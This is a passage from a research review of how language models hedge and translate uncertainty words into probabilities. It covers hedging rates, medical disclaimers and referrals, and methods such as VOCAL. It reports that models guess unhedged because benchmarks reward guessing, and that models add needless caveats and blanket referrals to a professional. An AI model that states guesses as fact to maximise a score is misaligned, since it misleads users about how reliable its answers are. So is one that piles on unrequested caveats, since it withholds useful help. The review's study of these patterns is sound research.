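| Human non-experts | 18 | 5.8 |
| Language models | 24 | 11.4 |

About a third of the models' markers were performed hesitancy, compared with a sixth of the experts'. The models also left the question open at the end of 24% of their essays, compared with 3% for experts. Performed hesitancy, like "a fair chance", is safe for the writer because no outcome could prove it wrong.

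The distinction is useful, but Bakhshi's test of it has weaknesses. Bakhshi used a language model to label the texts and didn't systematically check its labels against human ones. The prompts told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty. Bakhshi thinks these instructions reduced performed hesitancy, but they could just as well have increased it. The label "genuine" also describes only the form of the words. "Probably" counts as a genuine marker even when there is no reason to doubt the sentence it appears in, so these counts don't show whether a model's hedges are informative.

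### Tests that reward guessing

Other pressures lead models to hedge too little. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

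Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets ten of them right and scores 70, but also makes 30 false statements. A developer who chooses by score will pick the model that guesses. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

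They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, answering is better than "I don't know" when:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0, which simplifies to *p* > *t*

With a target of 50%, a mistake subtracts one point, and the guesser's score falls from 70 to 40. With a target of 90%, a mistake subtracts nine points. This is the same trade-off as in the formula for blame. Ordinary tests don't penalize confident mistakes, so a model maximizes its expected score by always answering.

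The argument is better at explaining why models guess than why they guess without hedging. The proof covers answers that decline the question, not hedged guesses. If a grader checks only whether the answer is correct, "It's probably Canberra" earns the same point as "It's Canberra", so the test neither rewards nor penalizes hedging. Something else would have to lead models to prefer unhedged wording.

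### Raters who preferred plain answers

Human ratings may be one reason models hedge too much or too little. Developers often train a chatbot by having people choose the better of two answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and scores the chatbot's answers during training. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied this process in models from 2023 and earlier. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, versions without this training used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while versions trained on human preferences did the opposite.

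They also tested a public reward model with questions about capital cities. It gave plain wording an average score of 4.03, confident wording such as "I'm certain it's" 0.82, and doubtful wording such as "I think it's" −1.86. In the human choices used to train reward models like this one, people picked doubtful answers 9% less often than plain ones. Emphatic certainty was slightly more common in the answers people rejected than in those they chose.

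The evidence is suggestive but has gaps. The reward model scored only the opening phrase, without the name of a capital, so its scores may partly reflect how it handled incomplete answers. In the human data, expressions of doubt were only slightly more common in rejected answers (5.0%) than in chosen ones (4.5%). Hedged answers may also have been worse in other ways, and raters might have rejected them for those faults. Zhou and colleagues give a plausible account of how older chatbots lost some of their hedges, but newer training methods could have quite different effects.

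### Fewer disclaimers, many referrals

People sometimes cite the decline in medical disclaimers as evidence that models have become less cautious. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from different years 500 medical questions, three times each. The share of answers stating that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

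The size of the fall is uncertain. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022, so the starting point could reflect one company's choices. The study also reports a fall from 19.6% to 1.05% for medical images, but this doesn't fit its figures for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four models from 2025, added disclaimers to 69% of its chest X-ray answers and over a quarter of its other image answers, which alone would put the four-model average near 10%.

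Results also depend heavily on the question and on what counts as a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in at most 12% of GPT-4o's answers about mammograms, but *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports them in 97% of the model's answers about children's hip X-rays. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found them in 83% of text answers about back pain but 28% of answers about images.

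*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger study, found no steady decline in disclaimers and no clear pattern across model generations. It collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models, and about 11% contained a disclaimer. Twenty-one models added one to fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus added one to 91%. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of crisis support, the median model met 8% of the criteria for disclaimers and the best met 85%.

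Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor, which remains very common. In the study by Flathers and colleagues, an AI judge found that 85% of answers recommended consulting a professional. In a validation sample, human coders found such advice in 74% of answers, compared with 85% for the judge. The three GPT-5.6 models almost never disclaimed expertise but referred nearly every patient and caregiver to a professional. Across all the models, the referral rate was 95% for patients and caregivers and 66% for clinicians asking about the same cases. The audience evidently affects this advice, regardless of how uncertain the model is about its answer.

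Referrals can still carry information about the patient. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, put 227 real patients' questions to four models and found a disclaimer or referral in 97% of the answers. The advice was more pressing when the case was more urgent. But three of the models usually told people to see a professional even when the human raters thought online advice was enough as a first step.

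Referrals this common can't help readers pick out the wrong answers, and disclaimers may be no better. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten invented eye emergencies and found almost no correlation between the share of DeepSeek R1's answers that had a disclaimer and the share that were potentially harmful. Ten cases are too few to be conclusive, but the result is consistent with models adding disclaimers because of the topic instead of the risk of error. Readers therefore don't necessarily lose a useful warning when models give fewer disclaimers.

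### What developers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models not to hedge too much or too little. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells models to express uncertainty where it matters to the user's decision, but discourages excessive hedging and repeated reminders that the assistant is an AI. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) still described the document as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

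The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, the kind of default that context overrides most easily. But the rule against regulated advice, which covers medicine and law, is at developer level, so an ordinary user can't switch it off. If training follows these priorities, cautions about a sensitive subject should be harder to remove than doubts about a particular claim, which would fit the constant referrals in medical answers.

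In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its own confidence, and lists "needless caveats" among the familiar failings of an overcautious assistant. Neither company's guidance sets a rate at which hedging becomes excessive, and a published aim doesn't show how a model behaves. GPT-6 Astra, for example, added redundant qualifications under rules that discourage them.

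### Over-hedging and under-hedging by task

Models tend to hedge too little when they answer short factual questions. Sadi and colleagues found that three quarters of wrong answers to such questions were unhedged. Models can hedge too much when someone asks them to defend a text against criticism, and they give routine cautions on medical subjects almost regardless of the case.

The evidence for over-hedging in revision is stronger than the evidence for under-hedging, because Liao and colleagues changed only the request, and the same model went from adding almost no ungrounded qualifications to adding about one per hundred words. The effect is limited to some models, though, since Claude and DeepSeek added very few under the same basic request. The evidence for under-hedging comes mostly from older or smaller models answering questions chosen to be difficult. A current leading model might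 hedge its factual errors more often, and studies of defensive writing can't show whether it does.

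## How language models translate between words and numbers

Even a well-placed hedge can mislead if the model and the reader attach different numbers to it. The simplest way to find out what number a model attaches to "likely" is to ask it, as psychologists do with people. The stronger models' answers are close to the human average for most words. But the answers depend on how the researcher asks the question, what language it is in, and whether the model would classify the hedged statement as true.

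### Eleven words and 19 models

Petridis and colleagues gave 19 models 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". In one prompt, they asked for the probability, as a whole number from 0 to 100, that an event described by the expression would happen. In a second prompt, they also asked for a short explanation. They ran each prompt ten times per expression on each model and compared the averages with Mosteller and Youtz's figures for people.

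On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people did. They hardly varied on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", and disagreed most on "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. Some readers put "possible" near 50% and others put it near zero, and the models' average is close to the first group.

Apart from the three fixed points, the models gave most words somewhat higher numbers than people did. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, while the models' add up to about 96%, a difference of about five points per word. The difference is about four points per word for "probable" and "improbable", and one or two for "very likely" and "very unlikely". The models' numbers for opposites also come closer to adding up to 100% than people's do.

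The shift looked about two points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones. Petridis and colleagues call this difference suggestive because it was barely significant with the first prompt and disappeared with the second.

Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier, but it made the models less alike and didn't remove the upward shift. It also caused some strange mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, once gave "impossible" a 90% chance after reversing the scale. GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" 1% because it estimated how likely the prompt's wording was to occur in ordinary text. Several stronger models varied more on "possible" when asked to explain their answers, perhaps because the explanation brought out both of the word's meanings.

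The upward shift may not hold for other models and questions. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) tested four chatbots on ten uncertainty words in March 2025, using questions that a patient might ask. The chatbots' average was lower than the human average for eight of the ten words, including "possible". The table shows six of the ten.

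| Word | People's average | Average of four chatbots | Lowest and highest chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 4% | 2%, 6% |
| Possible | 43% | 30% | 14%, 56% |
| Common | 59% | 36% | 17%, 66% |
| Probable | 70% | 70% | 63%, 75% |
| Likely | 72% | 69% | 67%, 74% |
| Usual | 75% | 42% | 15%, 53% |

The four chatbots gave nearly the same number for "likely", but their numbers for "possible" and "common" differed by more than 40 points. A patient who asks two of them what "possible" means could therefore get very different answers.

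"Common" is a particular problem because European guidelines for describing side effects define it as 1 to 10%. A patient who sees the word on a leaflet and asks a chatbot for a number is likely to get one that is far too high. The average number people give is even further from the official definition, so a chatbot that matched ordinary readers more closely would be less accurate here.

Most of these chatbots also avoided giving numbers unless the researchers required them. ChatGPT-4o gave no number in 94% of its replies to ordinary questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave none in 31%. Chatbots withheld numbers more often when the condition was serious or the patient sounded anxious.

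### From a number to a word and back

Petridis and colleagues devised a round-trip test to check whether a model translates consistently between words and numbers, which comparisons with people don't show. They picked a random number between 0 and 100 and asked the model for a word or short phrase that described that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own wording and asked for a number. If 80 became "very likely" and "very likely" became 85, the error was five points. They ran 150 round trips for each model.

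The researchers' standard for a bad score was the error of a model that ignores the question and always answers 50. A random number from 0 to 100 is 25 away from 50 on average, because the distance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50. A model with an error of 25 or more therefore did no better than it would have by ignoring the word.

A model with a limited set of words also cannot reach a perfect score of zero. A model that can return only *k* different numbers does best by dividing the scale into *k* equal bands and answering with the middle of each. Each band is 100/*k* points wide, and the true number is at most half a band from the middle and on average a quarter of a band. The lowest possible average error is therefore 25/*k*. When *k* is 1, the model always answers 50 and its average error is 25.

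| Model | Different numbers returned | Lowest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| *Always answering 50* | 1 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 8 | 3.1 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |
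| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

GPT-5.5 did best, with an error of 4.5 points. GPT-5.4 came close using only nine different numbers, so a model can do almost as well with few numbers if it uses them consistently. Four models did worse than if they had always answered 50.

A model can score worse than one that always answers 50, even if its answers aren't random. Always answering 50 is never off by more than 50 points, but a model that sometimes reverses the scale can turn 90 into "very likely" and "very likely" into 10, an error of 80. Petridis and colleagues link GPT-5.4 nano's poor score to this kind of confusion. They also shuffled each model's answers 5,000 times to see how often chance alone would do as well. GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen 14B clearly beat chance, Llama 3 8B was borderline, and Mistral 7B did not.

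Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. The error was 7.6 points for the 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 and 20.7 for the 8-billion one. Size may not be the only cause, because versions can also differ in their training.

The round-trip test measures whether a model uses uncertainty words consistently, not whether readers understand them as intended. A model that translated a 30% chance into "likely", and "likely" back into 30%, would have no error but would mislead nearly every reader. Ruling this out requires the comparison with human averages.

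### Whole sentences, pronouns and Chinese

In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) put 17 probability expressions into short sentences such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked models how probable the event was. They compared the models' answers with those of 123 people surveyed. The figures here are from the preprint, and the study later appeared in *npj Complexity*.

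GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly from people's for 11 of the 17 expressions, and GPT-4's differed for 12. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 points for "probable" and "unlikely". The two medians were the same for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". As in the later work, models and people agreed most closely in the middle and at the top of the scale.

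Part of the gap may come from how the question was worded. Tang and colleagues asked the model how likely it thought the event was, so its answer could reflect both the word's meaning and its own estimate of the event's likelihood. For example, a model told that a museum "probably" gets crowded on weekends has good reason to give a higher number than it usually gives for "probably". A separate study asked what the speaker believed, using statements nobody could check, and found that GPT-4's averages were within about five points of people's.

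Tang and colleagues also tried sentences about one person's habits, such as "She probably takes the bus to work", half with "she" and half with "he". The GPT models' answers varied less than people's, and for a few expressions the models gave the same number every time. The preprint reports rigid answers for both pronouns and no significant difference between them, with "probably" in GPT-4 coming closest (*p* = 0.07). It therefore doesn't support the statement by Kejriwal (2026), in *‘Probably’ doesn’t mean the same thing to your AI*, that changing "he" to "she" often made the estimates more rigid. Gender alone also can't explain differences between these sentences and the neutral ones, because the neutral ones were about other things, such as film festivals and airfields.

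Changing the language had a clearer effect. When the researchers translated the neutral sentences into Chinese, the median for "highly likely" moved by ten points in both GPT models. The median for "we doubt" moved by 40 points in GPT-4 and 65 in GPT-3.5. The translation may explain these larger shifts, since the usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huáiyí*, can also mean "suspect", which suggests that the statement is true.

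ERNIE-4, a model that the Chinese company Baidu trained mainly on Chinese text, differed significantly from the human survey on 12 of the 17 expressions. But the survey covered English expressions, and Chinese speakers may interpret the Chinese equivalents differently. Without a survey of Chinese readers, the result shows that the numbers differ between languages, but not that ERNIE-4 misreads Chinese.

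### When the model has its own opinion

*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ten models could keep another person's view separate from their own when reporting it. For example, if Maria says it is "likely" that Lima is the capital of Peru, a listener who knows she is right should still report that she is only fairly sure.

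Researchers first asked 94 people and ten language models what probability a speaker had in mind when using each of 14 uncertainty expressions. The statements were ones that nobody could check, such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets". They scored each answer by the chance that it matched the answer of a randomly chosen person. Always giving the most popular number would score 27.6%. Individual people averaged 17.6%, GPT-4 scored 24.4%, and seven of the ten models did significantly better than the average person.

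The models did well because they kept to the typical answer, while people's answers were more spread out. This makes a model a good guide to what "likely" means to readers as a group, but it can't show what the word means to a particular reader, whose interpretation may be far from the average.

The researchers then switched to general-knowledge statements, half of them true and half false. The speaker's hedge was the same in both cases, so estimates of the speaker's confidence should have been the same too. But the six best models' estimates were seven points lower on average when the statement was false. The gap was much smaller for people. The gap also depended on the word and was 49.5 points for "possible" and about 6 for "uncertain".

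The result held up in two further checks. Nine of the ten models showed a gap, ranging from about 6 to 17 points, on 400 new statements from school science questions. When the researchers allowed for randomness in the answers of three OpenAI models, the gaps were between 11 and 28 points.

Belem and colleagues give an example of the harm this could do. They asked ChatGPT for headlines about two invented studies. The researchers in one thought it "probable" that humans are the main cause of climate change, and those in the other thought it "probable" that early vaccination increases the chance of autism. ChatGPT used "conclude" in the first headline, and "suggests" and "possible link" in the second. Someone who asked for a faithful summary would get the wrong idea of how sure each team was, although the second headline may well serve the public better because the claim about autism is false.

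Newer research supports the general finding but hasn't settled whether current models still shift the numbers. In the closest follow-up, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open-weight models statements of the form "I believe that X" and asked, "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. The models were right 28 percentage points more often when X was true, and the gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember" in place of "I believe".

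With "I seriously doubt", the models did 14 points better when X was false. This would make sense if they were judging whether the doubt was justified instead of whether the user had it. Nguyen and Salim found more direct evidence. When they told the models not to check the facts, accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81% for verbs such as "believe" and "think". The models could evidently do the task, but often judged whether the claim was true instead.

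That test used yes-or-no questions and had no human comparison, so it can't show whether the seven-point gap has grown or shrunk. It also left out the leading closed models. It does suggest that telling a model to report the source's confidence, and not to judge the claim, is an easy precaution when using it to summarise hedged reports.

### Putting a given risk into words

Readers depend most on the opposite translation, from a probability to a word. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil tested it by giving nine models the output of an imaginary forecasting program. Each prompt contained 100 estimates, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, of the probability of a single event, such as a flood or a patient having cancer. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of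 seven for how certain the prediction was.

The two choices are separate because a forecaster can be very sure that a chance is close to 50%, as with a coin toss, or have only a vague idea of the chance. The first choice depends on where the estimates centre, and the second on how closely they agree.

The researchers compared pairs of predictions that had received different phrases and scored each model on how often the stronger phrase went with the higher value. They lowered the score of any model that left some of the phrases unused. A perfect score is 1. They call this score calibration, but a model could put every pair in the right order and still choose phrases that were too strong throughout.

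| Model | Score for likelihood | Score for certainty | Same likelihood phrase when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

GPT-5.4 was nearly perfect on likelihood and gave the same phrase every time it saw the same estimates. DeepSeek R1 7B was nearly as consistent, but its phrases had little to do with the probabilities. A user who repeated a question to check the answer would have found the two models about equally dependable.

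Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also compared the choices with published probability ranges for the likelihood phrases. GPT-5.4 was off by eight points on average and the other models in the comparison by 24 to 41. All nine models tended to overstate how likely the event was, though GPT-5.4 did so by only about one point.

This is the opposite of what Petridis and colleagues expected. They reasoned that if a model gives "unlikely" a higher number than people do, readers will take the word to mean a lower risk than the model's estimate, and a patient may worry too little about a side effect. That follows only if the model uses the words on the same scale it reports when asked about them. The two studies used different reference values and mostly different models, so they don't contradict each other outright, but they give no firm basis for telling readers to adjust a model's words up or down.

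The models handled certainty better than their low scores suggest. In every simulated prediction, the 100 estimates lay close together, with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points at most. Models lost marks for never using "completely uncertain", though it would have been an odd description of any of these predictions. When the researchers scored the phrases against the actual spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57.

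Still, the models mostly kept to "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" throughout, even though the widest spread of estimates for a given probability was about four times the narrowest. Adding the centre of the estimates and a measure of their concentration to the prompt didn't help. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models have difficulty choosing the words, not working out the statistics.

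A model can appear to translate well even if it always uses the same phrase. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues showed GPT-4 a list of 20 measurements and had it choose a phrase for the chance that the next one would fall within a given range. One score measured whether GPT-4 avoided choosing weaker phrases as the chance rose. GPT-4 did almost perfectly, because it often chose the same phrase at every level. It did much worse on a stricter score that didn't accept repeated phrases.

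### Knowing what a word means and when to use it

In all these tests, the researchers supplied either the word or the probability. A chatbot answering a factual question is given neither. It needs some indication of how likely its answer is to be wrong, and that indication has to affect its choice of words. The lookup table in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), which combines several studies of people, puts "very likely" at about 85%, but it doesn't help a model work out which of its answers are 85% likely to be right.

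Suppose two chatbots both translate "almost certain" as 95% and "likely" as 70%, and score equally well on the round-trip test. Each answers 100 questions, gets 85 right, and writes "almost certain" in 60 answers and "likely" in the other 40.

| | "Almost certain" answers that are right | "Likely" answers that are right | Information value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that hedges its weaker answers | 57 of 60 (95%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 0.09 bits |
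| Chatbot that hedges by subject or tone | 51 of 60 (85%) | 34 of 40 (85%) | 0 bits |

The second chatbot defines the words correctly, as the first does, but its choice between them doesn't depend on whether the answer is likely to be right. Teaching it better definitions therefore wouldn't help. Only its record on questions with known answers could reveal the problem.

A model that translates poorly between words and numbers can also hedge usefully. A small model that fails the round-trip test might still write "maybe" mostly in its wrong answers. A reader who noticed this could treat the word as a warning, whatever number the model assigns to it.

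## What a model's own hedges reveal about its answers

Researchers can collect the answers in which a model wrote "likely" and check how often they were correct, rather than asking the model what the word means. One test is whether hedges track correctness, meaning that hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones. The other is whether hedges track the model's internal confidence, which researchers usually estimate by repeating the question and seeing how often the answer changes.

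A model's hedges can track its internal confidence without helping a reader find its errors. Suppose a chatbot is asked 100 questions several times each, and on 50 of them it gives the same answer every time. If it hedges only on the other 50, its hedges track its internal confidence perfectly. But if 60% of the answers in each group are right, because the chatbot repeats many of its mistakes, a hedged answer is no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

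Suppose another chatbot hedges all its answers about sport and none about history, and gets 40% of the sport questions and 80% of the history questions right. Its hedges are a useful warning, even if its answers about sport are just as stable as those about history.

Readers mostly care whether an answer is correct, but the test of internal confidence helps developers find out why a hedge is misleading. The first chatbot's wording matches its confidence, so better wording wouldn't help unless its confidence also became more accurate. If a chatbot's wording ignores its confidence, changing the wording alone might help.

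### Fitting a score to each phrase

Jinhao Duan and colleagues presented a method called VOCAL in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. VOCAL gives each uncertainty phrase a score between 0 and 1 that reflects how often a model's answers containing that phrase are correct.

The researchers started with a table of how people read 115 phrases, from "impossible" at 0 to "definite" at 0.99. They built it by merging four sources that had measured the phrases differently. Where a source gave ranges, they took the midpoint, and where it used a scale from 1 to 7, they rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. Merging the sources produced a few oddities, such as "absolutely certain" (0.92) ranking below "certain" (0.96).

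The researchers then gave models a list of uncertainty phrases and asked them to work some naturally into their answers and list the ones they used. An answer's score is the average of its phrases' scores, so an answer containing "I think" (0.63) and "almost certain" (0.92) scores about 0.78.

Even with the human values, the wording predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where the AUROC was 0.41, meaning that its wrong answers tended to sound more confident, by human standards, than its right ones.

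VOCAL replaces the human values with scores learned from the model's own answers. If *c* is an answer's score, the penalty for that answer is:

−log *c* if the answer is right, and −log(1 − *c*) if it is wrong

A high score therefore brings a small penalty when the answer is right and a large one when it is wrong. The fitted scores are the ones that give the lowest average penalty. If a phrase appears on its own in 100 answers and 60 of them are right, its best score is 0.60. In this simple case, the fitted score equals the phrase's marker accuracy.

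Rare phrases are a problem because a few lucky or unlucky answers can push their scores to an extreme. VOCAL therefore adds a second penalty when similar phrases have different scores:

*γ* Σ *W*(*c*₁ − *c*₂)²

The sum covers pairs of phrases with scores *c*₁ and *c*₂. *W* is the similarity between the two phrases, and *γ* sets the strength of the smoothing. Duan and colleagues call this semantic smoothing, but their default similarity measure is based on shared three-letter sequences, which reflect spelling more than meaning. On that measure "likely" is closer to "unlikely" (0.67) than to "very likely" (0.44), and has no similarity to "probable". The smoothing can therefore pull the scores of opposite phrases together, although the effect is probably small at the chosen strength of 0.005.

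The researchers fitted the scores on 300 questions from each set and tested them on 1,000 others.

### "Very likely" at 0.355

On SciQ, a collection of science exam questions, GPT-4o's fitted scores reached an AUROC of 0.70. Two methods that used the probabilities GPT-4o assigned to the words of a single answer reached 0.66 and 0.65. So GPT-4o's hedges contained information about whether its answers were right. The hedges in Sadi and colleagues' study reached only 0.56, but nobody had asked those models to hedge.

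Some of the individual scores are surprising.

| Phrase | Human value | GPT-4o's fitted score on SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Confident | 0.900 | 0.839 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| Reasonable to assume | 0.605 | 0.355 |

Duan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o understands these words differently from people, but they fitted the scores to correctness and did not ask GPT-4o what probability each word conveys. When researchers do ask, the stronger models mostly give numbers close to the human average. GPT-4o could give 85% for "very likely" and still be right much less often when it uses the phrase. That would make it overconfident but wouldn't show that it misunderstands the words.

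### Other reasons for a low score

A phrase can also get a low score because the model uses it mainly on hard questions. For example, a model might get 90% of easy questions right and 40% of hard ones, whatever phrase it uses.

| Phrase | Easy answers | Hard answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I think" | 90 | 10 | 85% |
| "Very likely" | 10 | 90 | 45% |

"Very likely" gets a much lower score than "I think", although the two phrases are equally reliable on questions of the same difficulty. The low score is still useful to a reader who can't tell which questions are hard, but a reader who knows that a question is easy should ignore the score. The score could also be badly wrong for a new set of questions with a different mix of easy and hard ones.

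Scores are also harder to interpret when answers contain more than one phrase. Suppose answers with only "I think" are right 70% of the time, and answers with both "I think" and "likely" are right 35% of the time. The average of the two scores has to be 0.35, so if "I think" keeps its 0.70, "likely" gets 0. A phrase can therefore score zero even if some of the answers containing it were right.

Chance also affects the scores, and the published lists don't give the number of answers behind each one. GPT-4o's SciQ list has 23 phrases, so 300 training answers would provide an average of 13 per phrase if each answer contained one. Some phrases would have far fewer. If answers with "likely" are right 70% of the time overall but the sample contains only two of them, there is a 9% chance that both are wrong. The frequencies in the human table, such as 2,227 for "likely", count people's ratings,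 not the model's uses.

The scores also look odd. "Very likely" has exactly the same score as seven other phrases, including "because", "can" and "closely tied", which aren't expressions of doubt. Every score is a multiple of 1/31 on GPT-4o's list and of 1/25 on GPT-3.5 Turbo's list for the same questions. Fitting each phrase freely wouldn't normally produce such regular steps. The highest score on each list is exactly 1 and the lowest exactly 0, so the published figures may be ranks or rescaled values. If so, the 0.000 for "likely" means only that it tied for the lowest score.

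The scores also change a lot between models and subjects. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, "not completely confident" scored 0.003 on medical exam questions and 0.760 on SciQ. On the medical questions, "likely" scored 0.997, "highly probable" 1.000 and "highly likely" 0.008, although people read the last two almost identically. Of the 40 phrases scored on those questions, 34 were above 0.99 or below 0.04. These extremes are more likely to come from small samples or shared credit than from phrases that almost guarantee a right or wrong answer.

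Some phrases in the medical list may come from the questions. One asks for "the most likely underlying cause", and DeepSeek-V3.1's answer repeats "most likely". A model that copies a question's wording isn't necessarily expressing doubt.

The score of 0.355 is therefore not a reliable estimate of the probability that a "very likely" answer from GPT-4o is right. The AUROC of 0.70 is better evidence, because it measures how well the scores as a whole separated right from wrong among new answers. A few common phrases could produce most of that result even if the scores for rare phrases were meaningless.

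### One model's scores on another's answers

Duan and colleagues also tested whether scores fitted to one model's SciQ answers would work on another's. The AUROC stayed between 0.60 and 0.72, so the models' phrases have a fair amount in common. "I think" scored 0.710 for GPT-4o and 0.720 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but "can" scored 0.355 for one and 0.720 for the other.

This is a fairly easy test of transfer, because all the answers were to SciQ questions. If several models write "I think" on the same hard questions, a score learned from one will work on the others. GPT-3.5 Turbo's two lists suggest that scores transfer less well to a new subject than to a new model.

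A borrowed list can also put answers in roughly the right order without giving the right probabilities. Even with scores fitted to GPT-4o's own answers and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the gap between score and accuracy averaged 13 percentage points across three sets of mathematics and medical questions. A standard correction based on which answers were correct reduced the gap to 3 points. Anyone who wanted usable probabilities from the phrases would need graded answers from the same model on similar questions.

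### When unhedged answers fall in the middle

*Don't Pick a Winner*, a study from October 2026, found that answers without hedges, though they sound confident, were not the most reliable ones from two open-weight models. The models answered 675 factual questions using supplied facts and their own knowledge. The researchers asked each question four times, varying whether the supplied facts were correct, incomplete, wrong or contradictory.

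Each model first wrote short notes on what it knew. A small program, trained to predict which notes were true, gave each note a confidence level. The model then received each note labelled "I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly", and had to use matching words in its answer. The table shows how often the model was right in the part of the answer that came from its own knowledge.

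| Wording in the answer | Qwen3.5 35B: answers | Right | Llama 3.1 8B: answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| No hedge or confidence word | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |

For both models, unhedged answers were less reliable than confident ones and more reliable than doubtful ones. Their accuracy was close to the overall figure of about 62% for Qwen and 60% for Llama, so a reader could learn very little from the lack of a hedge. The wording as a whole carried about 0.05 bits of information for each model, roughly twice as much as in Sadi and colleagues' study.

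A plain statement is a mildly good sign that an answer is correct when the model never uses stronger wording. But if the model sometimes writes "I am confident", a reader can reasonably wonder why it left the phrase out.

Researchers can get misleading results if they count every expression of confidence or doubt as a hedge. If expressions of confidence such as "I am confident" count, 68% of Qwen's hedged answers were right, compared with 59% of the rest, so hedging looks like a sign of accuracy. If only expressions of doubt count, 36% of the hedged answers were right.

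The table shows that a model can put a good outside estimate into words, although Qwen left the estimate out of two thirds of its answers. It doesn't show how well the two models would hedge on their own, because the confidence levels came from a program that had learned from notes the researchers could check against a database. Each question also appeared in four versions, so the counts overstate the number of independent samples.

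### The confidence behind each word

A model's hedges may track correctness and still not match how consistently it gives the same answer. Duan and colleagues give two examples from DeepSeek-V3.1. When asked how to bring on a sneeze, it wrote that it was "not completely confident" but thought that looking into sunlight would work. That answer was right, and the model gave it in all five repeats. On a question about stomach disease, it wrote that it was "fairly confident" of a wrong answer, although its repeats produced three different answers. The repeats came from a prompt that didn't ask for hedges, so the comparison isn't exact.

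Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva reported in 2024 that the decisiveness of models' wording often differs from their internal confidence. Studies like theirs judge the words by how people read them. Liu and Cohan applied a weaker test in May 2026, asking only whether each model uses the words consistently, even if its usage differs from people's. If a model consistently wrote "perhaps" when it was nearly sure, a reader who knew this could still infer its confidence from the word.

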